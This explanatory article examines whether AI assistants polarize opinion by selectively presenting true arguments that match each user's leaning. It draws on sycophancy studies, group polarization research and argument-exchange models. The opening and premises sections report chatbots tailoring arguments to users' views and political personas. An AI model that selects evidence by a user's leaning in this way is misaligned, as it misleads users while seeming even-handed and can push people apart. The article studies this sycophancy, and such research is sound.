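# Selective evidence presentation as a mechanism of AI-driven opinion polarization

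## What polarization and selective evidence mean

Selective evidence presentation is the practice of giving someone only some of the true and relevant reasons on a question, selected by which side the reasons support. An AI assistant can make a different selection for each user. Suppose a city plans to charge drivers who enter its centre, and two residents ask the same assistant about the plan. One mentions that she leans towards supporting it. The assistant tells her that such charges cut traffic, speed up buses, clean the air and raise money for public transport, and ends by saying that they weigh most heavily on drivers with low incomes. The other mentions that he leans against it. The assistant tells him that the charge weighs most heavily on drivers with low incomes, pushes some traffic onto roads just outside the zone, is expensive to collect and can drive some customers away from shops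 in the centre, and ends by saying that it cuts traffic. Everything the assistant says is true, but each resident gets four reasons for the view they already held and one against it.

Real assistants do something similar, though less starkly. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, then let some of them discuss the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Averaged over 30 tasks, it offered 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Assistants can also tailor what they present to users who haven't stated their views. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used simulated users with political personas who did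 not state an ideology, and both systems recommended different news sources to different personas. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT adjusted its answers to eight questions after researchers gave it typically Republican or Democratic statements on unrelated topics.

Many people worry that conversations of this kind polarize opinion. A more specific worry is that the main cause is the assistant's choice of arguments, rather than its agreement, its praise or any impression it gives that other people think the same. Testing that claim requires defining "polarization" carefully, because the word has several meanings, and polarization can rise in one sense while falling in another.

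### Senses of polarization

*Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) defines attitude extremity as the distance between one person's opinion and the neutral point of a scale. On a scale from −5 to +5, a person at −4 is as extreme as a person at +4. Divergence is the distance between the average opinions of people who began on opposite sides. Conlon and Schwardmann use "polarization" to mean divergence, specifically the difference in average choices between participants who first leaned up and those who first leaned down.

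Take two camps of equal size, supporters and opponents of the driving charge, and let everyone in a camp hold the same opinion.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Average extremity | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| After each camp hears its own side's reasons | +3 | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| After both camps hear the supporters' reasons | +4 | +1 | 2.5 | 3 |

In the bottom row, people have become more extreme on average but have also moved closer together, so a study that finds a rise in extremity has not shown a rise in divergence. A rise in divergence does imply a rise in average extremity when the camps are equal in size, because two averages on opposite sides of neutral can move apart only if one moves outwards by more than the other moves inwards. This can fail when the camps are unequal. If nine supporters drift from +3 to +2 while a single opponent goes from −1 to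 −4, divergence rises from 4 to 6 but average extremity falls from 2.8 to 2.2.

Affective polarization is dislike of the other side. Survey researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate how warmly they feel towards a party or its supporters, as *The evolving study of political polarization* describes. According to *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, it can grow between ideological groups even when their positions stay the same or become more moderate. The camps in the bottom row of the table could move one point closer on the charge while their ratings of each other fall from 45 degrees to 30. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* reports that disagreement on issues and animosity between parties are only moderately correlated. The claim about assistants concerns extremity and divergence, so evidence for it would not show that assistants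 make people dislike each other.

Polarization can also mean a state or a process. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) uses the word for a distribution of beliefs with convinced people at both ends, and notes that psychologists also use it for a process in which people who see the same evidence move in opposite directions. An assistant that selects evidence can polarize people without that process. The two residents saw different evidence, so they could reason in the same way and still move apart.

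### Group polarization

The idea that one-sided talk makes opinions more extreme goes back to Stoner (1961), *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sunstein (1999) recounts in *The Law of Group Polarization* that, until then, most people assumed that committees compromise and so avoid risk. Stoner gave graduate students of industrial management twelve problems. In one, a man with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to name the lowest chance of the company's survival at which he should go. They answered alone, discussed each problem until their group agreed unanimously, then answered privately again. Twelve of the thirteen groups shifted towards risk. In the private answers afterwards, 39% had moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution,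 and 45% had not moved.

This "risky shift" turned out to be one half of a wider pattern. Discussion reliably made groups more cautious about some problems, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) then found a similar shift in French students' attitudes, where no risk was involved. Lamm and colleagues report that, on a scale from −3 to +3, discussion raised the students' average opinion of Charles de Gaulle from 0.90 to 1.18 and lowered their opinion of Americans from −0.61 to −1.09. Psychologists came to call this pattern group polarization. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, their average opinion moves further that way. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) counts more than 200 studies that confirm it.

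When two such groups lean in opposite directions, group polarization also produces divergence. Myers and Bishop (1970) had more and less racially prejudiced participants discuss race relations in separate groups. On a scale from −9 to +9, the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced groups from +2.94 to +3.41, which widened the gap from about 4.0 points to 6.4.

A group's average can become more extreme, however, even when none of its members do. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2. Their average is +1.5, and their average individual extremity (distance from zero) is 2.5. If discussion moves only the dissenter, from −2 to 0, the group's average rises to +2 while average individual extremity falls to 2. Lamm and colleagues suspected that much of the early evidence reflected minorities giving way like this, although they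 accepted that a later experiment by Myers and Bishop had found individuals becoming more extreme too.

Psychologists explain group polarization mainly by persuasive arguments theory, in which discussion supplies new arguments, mostly on one side, or by social comparison, in which people learn where others stand and want to compare well with them. Neither explanation requires people to be foolish. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) points out that someone with a weak preference who hears new arguments for it may be right to strengthen it. A person alone with an assistant is not in a group, but if polarization comes mainly from hearing new arguments, a single speaker with a large stock of them could have the same effect as a group of people who agree with the listener.

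### Why an assistant might take the user's side

A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary prose. Engineers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. People then compare different answers to the same request, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and that the model generalizes from their ratings. A rating does not record whether the rater preferred an answer because it was accurate or because it agreed with them.

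The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that will probably say yes whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Commercial pressure may also encourage sycophancy, though the evidence is mixed. Participants in the experiments behind *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* trusted and preferred sycophantic models. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, so users may like sycophancy only up to a point.

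The term "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) separates factual sycophancy, in which a model moves towards a user's belief by more than the evidence warrants, from overpraising a user's work and from excessive approval of a user's personal judgements. It also warns that fixing one may not fix the others. Presenting evidence selectively is another behaviour, and an assistant could do it in a neutral tone.

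### A definition of selective evidence presentation

The argument pool for a question is the set of all arguments, for and against, that anyone could raise on it. An assistant presents evidence selectively when it omits true and relevant arguments from that pool, when the user's leaning determines which ones it omits, and when the user has neither asked for a one-sided answer nor learned that the answer is one-sided. The dependence on the user's leaning is called user-dependent selection. Researchers can detect it by asking the same question many times, varying only the leaning that the user expresses, and checking whether the mix of arguments changes. The definition does not require any intent on the model's part.

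Several neighbouring practices fall outside it.

The most obvious distinction is between selective evidence and false claims. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models a bot that answers impartially on some turns and sycophantically on others. On a sycophantic turn, it gives whichever reply most strengthens the user's belief in the hypothesis she has just stated. If she suspects a danger, the bot may report a severe allergic reaction that did happen, or it may make a false claim. Only the true report is selective evidence, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it.

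Framing changes the wording and leaves the information alone. "Traffic fell by a fifth" and "four-fifths of the traffic remained" report one fact.

Validation is agreement, praise or reassurance that adds no evidence. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, divides social sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A chatbot could score high on all three without offering an argument. In real conversations, validation and selective evidence usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate.

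A fixed lean is a tilt in the evidence that is the same for every user. It pushes both camps in the same direction, as in the bottom row of the table, so it can shift a whole population without widening the gap between them. In practice, a fixed lean can be hard to tell from user-dependent selection. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduces a familiar left lean in 30,990 responses from six leading models. But the answers shifted when the prompt hinted at a different sort of user, so part of the apparent lean was accommodation to the user the model had inferred.

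In open advocacy, listeners know which side the advocate is on and can discount the arguments accordingly, even when the arguments are tailored to them. For example, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asks survey respondents to imagine an AI campaign chatbot that disagrees with them and adapts its arguments to the concerns they express.

### Hard cases

A debater asks for the strongest possible case in favour of the driving charge, and the assistant gives ten reasons for it and none against. The answer is one-sided because the debater requested it, and the debater knows that the opposing reasons are missing. A supporter and an opponent of the charge who both ask for this case should get the same ten reasons. If the opponent's version included caveats that the supporter's lacked, the assistant would be fitting its answer to the user's leaning. A leading question such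 as "why is the charge a good idea?" is harder to judge, because the user may want a one-sided case or may have phrased an open question badly.

Short answers have to omit something. If an assistant has room for three reasons and there are four on each side, it cannot represent both sides equally. If it drew the three at random, all three would be supporting reasons in one of every fourteen answers on average, so a single one-sided answer proves very little. Omission becomes selection only when the reasons included across many answers depend on the user's view, so that supporters keep getting one set of three and opponents another. An assistant that gave everyone the three strongest reasons, whichever side they favored, would not be selecting evidence in this sense.

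On some questions, the evidence strongly favours one side. An accurate assistant asked whether human activity is warming the climate will give nearly all its space to the evidence that it is, whoever asks. The supporting share of that answer, the fraction of its arguments that favour the user's leaning, might be nine-tenths for a user who accepts the finding and one-tenth for a user who doubts it. The answer is still not selective, because both users read the same thing. An assistant that gave only the doubter five arguments on each side would look more even-handed but would be tailoring the evidence. The definition therefore requires that users get the same evidence, but does not specify a fair balance for any given question.

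The hardest case is a user who gives relevant facts along with their leaning. A nurse who opposes the charge because she drives home from night shifts should hear about night-time exemptions, which matter much less to an office worker. Here the assistant should respond to what the user has written. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* shows that reducing sycophancy without deciding how much weight a user's words deserve also makes models less responsive to context in general. A clean comparison has to vary the user's leaning while keeping their circumstances fixed.

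### The claim in five premises

The claim that selection is the main way in which assistants polarize opinion rests on five premises.

1. **Arguments move opinions more than knowledge of others' positions does.** If people mainly shifted because they learned what others think, the mix of arguments in an answer would matter little.
2. **Assistants choose arguments by the user's leaning.** A fixed lean would not be enough, because it moves everyone the same way.
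3. **Users do not correct for this.** Someone who knew that an assistant always favours the asker's side would treat four supporting reasons as weak news. Selection neglect is the failure to make that correction: treating the evidence one sees as if nobody had chosen it.
4. **This channel outweighs validation and perceived consensus.** An assistant that praises a user and hints that most people agree might polarize opinion without any help from its arguments.
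5. **The net effect of use is to push people further apart.** The comparison is with the same people had they not consulted an assistant, and the outcome is divergence.

These can occur separately, and the early evidence suggests that they do. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme. The one-sided presentation of facts drove that change, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. Participants also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. Those findings favour premises 3 and 4. Conlon and Schwardmann's results support premise 2 but count against premise 5. Their chatbot favoured supporting arguments, yet participants' choices ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of participants who had no chat. Prompting the chatbot to be more sycophantic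 weakened this narrowing, so sycophancy did push choices apart, but something else in the conversations, perhaps useful information, had a larger effect in the opposite direction. However, the extra-sycophantic chatbot was more flattering and more agreeable as well as more one-sided, so any of the three could have caused its effect.

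## Persuasive arguments theory

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive arguments theory in the 1970s to explain why discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. They treated an opinion as a balance of reasons. A resident considering a driving charge, for example, recalls some of the arguments she has heard for and against it, and leans towards the side whose arguments carry more weight. Discussion changes her opinion only if it changes which arguments she can recall.

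Each argument in the pool has a direction (for or against), a persuasiveness, and an availability, which is the chance that a given person already knows it. A group moves because of arguments that only some members know, since an argument known to everyone has had its effect before discussion starts and one known to nobody never comes up. Burnstein and Vinokur's 1974 model is about these "partially shared" arguments. In *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) later studied how polarization depends on a message's novelty and its validity, meaning how acceptable it is.

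### A worked example

Suppose the eight arguments about the driving charge, four on each side, are equally persuasive, and a person's opinion is scored as the number of arguments they know for the charge minus the number they know against it. Three friends who each stand at +1 meet and share all the arguments they know. Their opinions afterward depend on how their knowledge overlapped before they met.

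| Group | What each friend knows beforehand | Before | What all three know afterwards | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered reasons for | "It cuts traffic", one other reason for (different for each friend), and one shared reason against | +1 | 4 for, 1 against | +3 |
| Everything shared | The same two reasons for and one against | +1 | 2 for, 1 against | +1 |
| Scattered reasons against | The same two reasons for, and one reason against (different for each friend) | +1 | 2 for, 3 against | −1 |

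In the top row, all three friends end up more extreme than any of them was at the start. In the middle row, they have nothing to tell each other, so nobody changes position. In the bottom row, three supporters of the charge persuade each other to oppose it. Someone who knew only their starting positions would have expected the same result in every row.

Real groups mostly behave like the top row, which the theory explains by proposing that the pool of arguments usually favors one side. Suppose the pool holds P arguments for and C against, and each person knows any given argument with probability p, independently of what others know. One person's opinion is p(P − C) on average. After n people share all the arguments they know, each knows every argument that at least one of them knew, so the average opinion becomes [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ](P − C). With three people and p = 0.5, the multiplier on P −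 C rises from 0.5 to 0.875. There is no shift when p is 0 or 1, and for three people the shift is largest when each knows about 42% of the arguments.

Even if the pool of arguments is balanced, a like-minded group can form because its members happen to know more arguments on one side. Suppose each member knows two of the four arguments for the charge and one of the four against, picked at random. If two such people share everything they know, they move from +1 to +1.25 on average. Five people end at about +0.8 and ten at about +0.2, because a large group that shares everything brings out nearly the whole pool. On a balanced question, lasting polarization therefore requires people to hold back some arguments, forget some, or hear from only a few others.

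These calculations add arguments up, whereas many models average them. The difference matters for someone who already knows only supporting arguments, because one more raises the sum but leaves the average unchanged. In *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, Hinsz and Davis (1984) reported an experiment in which both the number and the persuasiveness of arguments influenced opinions. They concluded that a weighted average is incomplete because it does not account for the effect of number.

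### Separating arguments from positions

In an ordinary discussion, people reveal both their positions and their reasons, so a later shift in opinion is equally consistent with social comparison and persuasive arguments. Burnstein and Vinokur spent much of the 1970s trying to separate the two explanations.

In experiments published in 1973, each group member was assigned a side to argue. In some groups, listeners could not tell whether speakers believed what they were saying. Opinions still shifted if the speakers were defending their own choices, because they had good reasons to offer. In other groups, everyone argued against their own choice and everyone knew it. Listeners could work out where the others stood, but they heard weaker arguments, and the usual shift did not appear.

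People sometimes shift their choices after learning what others chose, even without hearing any arguments, which is awkward for the theory. Burnstein and Vinokur suspected that such people wonder why the others chose as they did and think of the reasons themselves. In a 1975 experiment, they told participants what others had chosen on a dilemma. Some participants then wrote arguments about that dilemma, while others had to write about a different one, which kept them from thinking about the first. Choices shifted only among people who both knew the others' choices and had the chance to think of reasons for them.

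That result defends the theory but makes it harder to test. If learning others' positions can prompt a person to think of arguments, then almost any effect of positions can be explained as an effect of arguments, unless the experimenter prevents that thinking, as Burnstein and Vinokur did. Sanders and Baron objected in 1977 that both processes contribute, with social comparison motivating people to shift and arguments making the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that persuasive arguments alone are an adequate explanation, but a 1986 meta-analysis found evidence for both processes.

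A more decisive comparison came from groups without a majority. When most members favour one side, both theories predict that the group's average will move further that way. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, a 1978 paper by the same two psychologists, examines groups split into two camps of similar size, where the predictions differ. Persuasive arguments theory implies that each camp will hear reasons it had not considered, so the gap between them should shrink. Social comparison, on their reading, implies that the gap should grow. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, they found what they called massive depolarization. The ordinary group shift also appeared but was small by comparison.

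The theory can accommodate both effects at once. Suppose supporters of the driving charge know all four reasons for it and one against, which puts them at +3. Opponents know one of the reasons for it and three against, including the one supporters know, which puts them at −2. After they share all their reasons, everyone knows four for and three against and stands at +1. The gap between the two sides has fallen from 5 to 0, while the group's average has moved further from neutral, from +0.5 to +1. Depolarization was also weaker on more popular topics, which fits the theory if people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

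How much this weakens social comparison theory depends on whom people compare themselves with. If they compare themselves only with their own camp, the gap between the camps should widen. But people who want to look reasonable to the whole group might move towards the middle, in which case the experiments would not distinguish the theories.

The importance of novelty is less well supported than the importance of arguments in general. In the experiment behind *Silent minority*, participants read nine pieces of information about Donald Trump, three favourable and six unfavourable, then joined an online chat in which most people disliked him. Confederates in the chat raised either information the participant had just read or new information. The results did not support the theory's premise about unshared arguments. Trump may be a poor test, because most people's opinion of him rests on far more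 than nine facts, so one more may have little effect. Brauer and colleagues also found, in two studies that varied how often people expressed their own attitudes, that repetition may account for part of the polarization in group discussions. A strict version of the theory predicts no change from repeating one's own view, because the speaker learns nothing new.

### From groups to populations

Small groups polarize when their members lean the same way. Researchers have found it harder to explain how a whole society splits into two camps. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked what assumptions would produce such a split, since models of social influence kept ending in consensus. In most of these models, people move towards the average of the opinions around them, which cannot take anyone beyond the initial range of opinions. Later modellers got populations to split by adding "negative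 influence", in which people move away from those they dislike or strongly disagree with. Experiments testing this effect have given mixed results.

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, showed that a population can split even if people don't try to distance themselves from those they disagree with. In their computer model, each simulated person has a limited number of arguments in mind, and the average of those arguments gives the person's opinion, between −1 and +1. At each step, the program picks a person and a partner, then copies one of the partner's arguments at random to that person. If the argument is new to them, they drop the one they have gone longest without hearing. The only other assumption is homophily, the tendency to talk to people with similar opinions. The chance of picking a partner is proportional to the pair's similarity raised to the power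 h. When h is 0, everyone is equally likely to be picked. When h is 9, someone half the scale away is 512 times less likely to be picked than someone who agrees exactly.

In one run with h = 9, Mäs and Flache gave each of 100 simulated people five random arguments for and five against, from a pool of 30 on each side. Everyone's opinion therefore began at exactly zero, and would have stayed there if people had simply averaged their opinions. In this model, a person could gain an argument for and lose one against, and then tend to talk to others who had drifted the same way, but no one tried to differ from anyone else. After about 10,000 exchanges, opinions had spread across the whole scale, and after 15,000 they had formed two clusters. After 30,000, nearly everyone was at one extreme or the other.

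The split needs strong homophily. Mäs and Flache ran 500 simulations at each of several strengths of homophily (h), with 20 simulated people who each kept six arguments in mind. Below h = 3, every run ended in consensus. At h = 3, one run out of 500 ended in a complete split, and splits became more common as h rose further. People who sometimes talk to the other side pick up counter-arguments and pass them on to their own side, which moves everyone's opinions back towards the middle. The split also depends on forgetting. If people kept every argument they met, all of them would eventually know the whole pool and hold moderate opinions.

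Pedraza, Saintier and colleagues (2024) modeled the mechanism mathematically in *Analytical insights from a model of opinion formation*. Each person holds M arguments, and at each exchange drops one at random and takes one at random from a partner. Two people exchange arguments with probability (1 − Δa)^α, where Δa is the difference between their shares of supporting arguments and α is the strength of homophily. With α = 0, opinions settle into a single-peaked distribution for any M. With M = 2, any homophily drives everyone to an extreme. With M = 3 and a population that starts evenly balanced, people at the extremes outnumber those in the middle once α passes about 0.71. For larger M, a split requires stronger homophily.

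The same equations keep the population's average opinion constant, so a group that starts out leaning one way never leans further on average. Because the model ignores novelty, it reproduces a split but not the group shift that Stoner found. It includes which side each argument supports but not which argument it is, so nobody in the model can hear a reason that is new to them, the way the three friends in the top row of the table did.

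*An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (2018) compares the effect of homophily, the tendency to choose like-minded company, to the origin of species. In its model, homophily splits the pool of arguments as mating barriers split a gene pool. People may also acquire a one-sided stock of arguments because they accept an argument more readily when it fits what they already think. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) reports simulations in which even a small tendency of this kind made a split the most likely outcome, at a level of homophily that otherwise led to moderate consensus.

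Mäs and Flache also tested their model on people. They put eight participants at a time in separate cubicles and asked each where a new leisure centre should go between two imaginary towns, on a scale from −50 to +50. Each participant got three arguments, two for one town and one for the other. They then had seven exchanges by computer, three with people whose arguments mostly favoured the same town and four with people whose arguments mostly favoured the other. Depending on the condition, participants exchanged only opinions, only arguments, or both.

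| What participants exchanged | Change per exchange with similar partners | Change per exchange with opposed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | −0.21 (not distinguishable from zero) | −1.01 |
| Arguments only | +1.71 | −2.75 |
| Opinions and arguments | +1.91 | −2.74 |

The figures are changes in an index of how far the group had split into two opposed camps. Talking to similar people widened the split only when participants exchanged arguments. Talking to opposed people narrowed it in every condition, which matches the 1978 depolarization result and shows no sign of negative influence. Adding opinions to arguments made no significant difference.

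However, the experiment favours the theory in several ways. Participants who favoured the same town all received the same argument for the other town, so only supporting arguments could be new to them in the first three exchanges. Mäs and Flache dropped six of their 18 sessions because more than one participant's first opinion went against the balance of the arguments they had been given, which removed the people who fitted the theory least. That left four groups in each condition, too few to rule out a modest extra effect of knowing others' opinions. Participants also knew nothing about the towns beforehand, whereas someone with a view on abortion or immigration has already heard many of the arguments.

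### Personalization and the other side's arguments

The population models are relevant to an older worry that search engines and social networks polarize people by showing them what they already agree with. Mäs and Bischofberger argued in 2015 that the effect of this personalization depends on how people influence one another. Keijzer and Mäs make the same point in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (2022) by contrasting two families of models.

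In models of opinion dynamics, personalization can increase or reduce polarization, depending on how people respond to opposing views. In "reinforcement" models, which include argument exchange, people who agree give each other new reasons and become more extreme, while people who disagree moderate each other. Personalization polarizes in these models because it increases contact between people who agree and reduces contact between people who disagree. In "rejection" models, people move closer to those who are similar and away from those who are very different. Personalization reduces polarization here because it prevents encounters that would push people further apart. Over time, extremists meet mostly people slightly less extreme than themselves, who draw them back towards the middle.

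Some evidence supports rejection. Keijzer and Mäs cite a large field experiment in which people who saw online content far from their own views became more extreme, though another found that content from the opposite camp reduced hostility and left opinions unchanged. According to *Should we burst our filter bubbles?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, there is good reason to believe that information that challenges people's beliefs can widen divisions, in which case strong personalization would prevent some polarization. The article cautions that research on social influence is limited and mostly covers face-to-face conversation.

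Keijzer and Mäs doubt whether short social media posts contain enough argument for persuasive arguments theory to apply, and they note that most of the theory's support comes from offline discussion. An assistant's answer can easily contain six developed arguments, so in this respect the reinforcement models fit assistants better than social media. People may also feel less of the hostility behind rejection when the opposing reasons come from a program that belongs to neither camp, although that is a guess about how people see assistants.

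### Predictions for a single adviser

Burnstein and Vinokur wrote about groups, but their account can also apply to a single source of arguments. Under the adding rule, a user's opinion should change by the sum of d × w × (1 − k) over all the arguments in an AI's answer, where d is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, w is the argument's persuasiveness, and k is the chance that the user already knows it.

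People tend to know their own side's case best, so the (1 − k) term means that an even-handed answer can make them more moderate. Suppose a supporter of the driving charge knows three of the four arguments for it and one of the four against, which puts her at +2. The assistant gives her two randomly chosen arguments on each side. On average, half an argument for the charge and one and a half against it are new to her, which moves her to +1.

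A somewhat one-sided answer could do the same. If k_s is the proportion of supporting arguments the user already knows, and k_o the proportion of opposing ones, the supporting share that leaves her opinion unchanged is

(1 − k_o) / [(1 − k_s) + (1 − k_o)].

This supporter's break-even point is a supporting share of 75%. At a share of 60%, an assistant would favour her side but still draw her towards the middle, which is one possible reason why Conlon and Schwardmann's participants converged. The same answer would make a newcomer who knows equally little of both cases more extreme, because his break-even point is 50%. The break-even point also depends on how people combine arguments. If they average them, the supporter becomes more extreme only when more than three-quarters of the arguments that are new to her are on her side, which requires a supporting share above 90%. Hinsz and Davis's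 finding that the number of arguments matters suggests that the true figure is lower.

This assumes that the assistant picks at random within each side. A friend who shares the supporter's view would soon run out of new arguments, but an assistant with a very large pool could keep finding supporting arguments she has not heard, and each would have its full effect. Two answers with the same share of supporting arguments could therefore affect her quite differently, depending on how many of those arguments are new to her. The theory also predicts that effects shrink over repeated conversations on one topic, unless the assistant keeps adding new arguments, and that they are larger on unfamiliar questions than on ones the user has argued about for years.

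An assistant could also moderate opinions by presenting a balanced pool of arguments in a single answer. Ten friends who told each other everything ended up near the middle because they had uncovered almost all of such a pool. If the assistant instead selects arguments by which side they support, it has the effect of extreme homophily, even on someone who never chose like-minded company. In Mäs and Flache's simulations, occasional contact with the other side was enough to prevent a split, but Keijzer and Mäs warn that a slight increase in homophily can tip a population from consensus into polarization. A modest change in what assistants leave out could therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on what else people hear.

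The theory predicts that knowing the assistant's position, or being validated by it, will add little to the effect of its arguments. The 1975 experiment suggests one exception, since a user who learns that the assistant agrees with her might stop to think of reasons why, and those reasons could move her. If she reads on without doing so, the agreement should not move her. Brauer and colleagues' work on repetition suggests another exception, because a long chat gives a user many chances to restate her view, which may harden it even if the assistant contributes nothing new.

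The prediction of persuasive arguments theory is clearest when an assistant's arguments conflict with its stated position. If the assistant tells the supporter that it opposes the charge, but most of the arguments it gives that are new to her favour the charge, the theory predicts that she will support it more strongly. If the assistant says it agrees with her but then gives her three good objections she had never considered, she should become less sure.

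## Social comparison and other explanations of group polarization

Social comparison theory holds that people shift their opinions because they learn where others stand, knowledge that has almost no role in persuasive arguments theory. People want to be good examples of whatever their group values, whether that is boldness, prudence or concern for clean air, and they can only judge this by looking at others. The psychologist Roger Brown, quoted by Brauer and colleagues, wrote in 1974 that to be virtuous is to be "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree".

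The theory also assumes that people initially underestimate how strongly others in their group hold the view they share. A supporter of the driving charge who stands at +2 may think she is keener than most of her friends, because she guesses that their average is +1. During discussion, she learns that it is +2. To regain the standing she thought she had, she takes a more extreme position, and so does everyone else who made the same mistake.

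How far group members move depends on what they want. Suppose four friends stand at +1, +2, +2 and +3, and each wants to be at least level with the group's average of +2. Only the friend at +1 has to move. When he reaches +2, the average rises to +2.25, which leaves three of them slightly behind. If they keep adjusting, the group drifts towards +3 but never passes it. Suppose instead that each friend wants to be half a point ahead of the average. Four people cannot all be ahead of their own average, so they keep moving outwards until they reach the end of the scale. Real groups shift much less than that, so either the motive is weak or something opposes it.

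Brown, Lewandowsky and Huang (2022), in *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes*, propose an opposing motive. In their model, people dislike appearing extreme among their neighbours but also dislike misrepresenting themselves. Their example is Alison, whose private attitude is 0.3 on a scale from 0 (left-wing) to 1 (right-wing) and whose eight nearest neighbours express views clustered around 0.7. Comparison with them moves her expressed attitude towards the centre, to 0.48. The model still produces polarization if people can move, because those with extreme private attitudes settle among others like themselves and no longer moderate what they say. In almost all of the simulations nobody's private attitude changes, so expressed attitudes polarize only because people become more candid.

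### Positions without arguments

The most direct test of social comparison is to show people others' positions without any arguments. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments by Baron and Roper (1976) and by Myers (1978) in which seeing the average answer, or the spread of answers, was enough to polarize people who had not had a discussion.

Baron and Roper used an optical illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to drift. People differ widely on how far it moves. According to Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, Muzafer Sherif used the same illusion in 1936 and found that people who gave their estimates together converged toward the middle. Baron and Roper told participants that seeing more movement was a sign of intelligence, and estimates then rose when people heard each other's. The textbook chapter attributes the difference between Sherif's result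 and group polarization to the lack of discussion in his experiments. But Baron and Roper's participants had no discussion either, which suggests that the difference arose because Sherif's participants had no reason to favor higher or lower estimates. Persuasive arguments theory has trouble explaining Baron and Roper's result, because the apparent movement of a light gives people very little to argue about.

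Sanders and Baron drew on such findings in 1977 to object that arguments alone were not enough to explain polarization. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur answered that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization, and their 1973 experiments support both claims. But a cause can be neither necessary nor sufficient and still matter greatly, as smoking does for lung cancer. Burnstein and Vinokur also speculated about extending their theory to settings with few arguments.

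Neither theory, as psychologists usually state it, predicts how large a shift will be. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) points out that, on a strong reading, both predict a move to the extreme in every like-minded group that meets their conditions, however much opinions vary within it. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) calls this a major problem. More exact versions of the theories avoid it. Under the "at least level with the average" rule, four friends who all stand at +2 stay where they are, while four who range from +1 to +3 shift. Persuasive arguments theory likewise predicts no shift among friends who already know the same reasons. To test either version, researchers must measure what each member knows, or what each thinks the others believe, before the discussion starts.

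### Isenberg's meta-analysis

By the 1980s many psychologists were asking when each process operates rather than which theory was right. Hale (1984), in *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes*, for example, proposed that both processes produce shifts and that ambiguity mediates their effects. Two years later Daniel Isenberg published a meta-analysis that textbooks still cite. He pooled 33 independent effects from 21 articles published between 1974 and 1982, and expressed each as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.44 for social comparison and 0.75 for persuasive arguments. Squaring these figures shows that social comparison accounted for about 19% of the variation in shifts and persuasive arguments for about 56%. Isenberg concluded that the two processes work together and that the effects of arguments tend to be larger.

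These averages are strong evidence that both processes exist, but weaker evidence that arguments are inherently more powerful, because the experiments did not present arguments and other people's positions in equal amounts. Suppose each new argument moves people by half a point on average, and learning the group's average position moves them by one point. An experimenter who supplies four arguments will find that arguments have twice the effect of positions, while one who supplies a single argument will find that they have half the effect.

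Some researchers, including Bishop and Myers in 1974, counted the arguments on each side and checked how well the balance predicted a group's average shift. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores because they hide differences between individuals, so any effects of this kind in Isenberg's sample would have raised his figure for arguments. The two treatments are also hard to separate, because someone who hears five reasons for the driving charge can guess the speaker's position, and someone who learns the position can guess at the reasons.

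Witte and Ponocny (2024), in *Meta-analysis*, object more broadly to building theories from pooled effects. They argue that most experimenters have not adequately checked that their treatments isolate the intended process, and that a theory should predict the size of an effect as well as its existence. Neither theory of group polarization predicted the size of the pooled effects, 0.44 and 0.75.

An unequal dose is less of a defect when studying assistants, though, because how much of each kind of information they deliver matters in practice. An assistant can report the average opinion of a user's peers only once before it stops being new information, but it can supply new arguments for as long as the conversation lasts.

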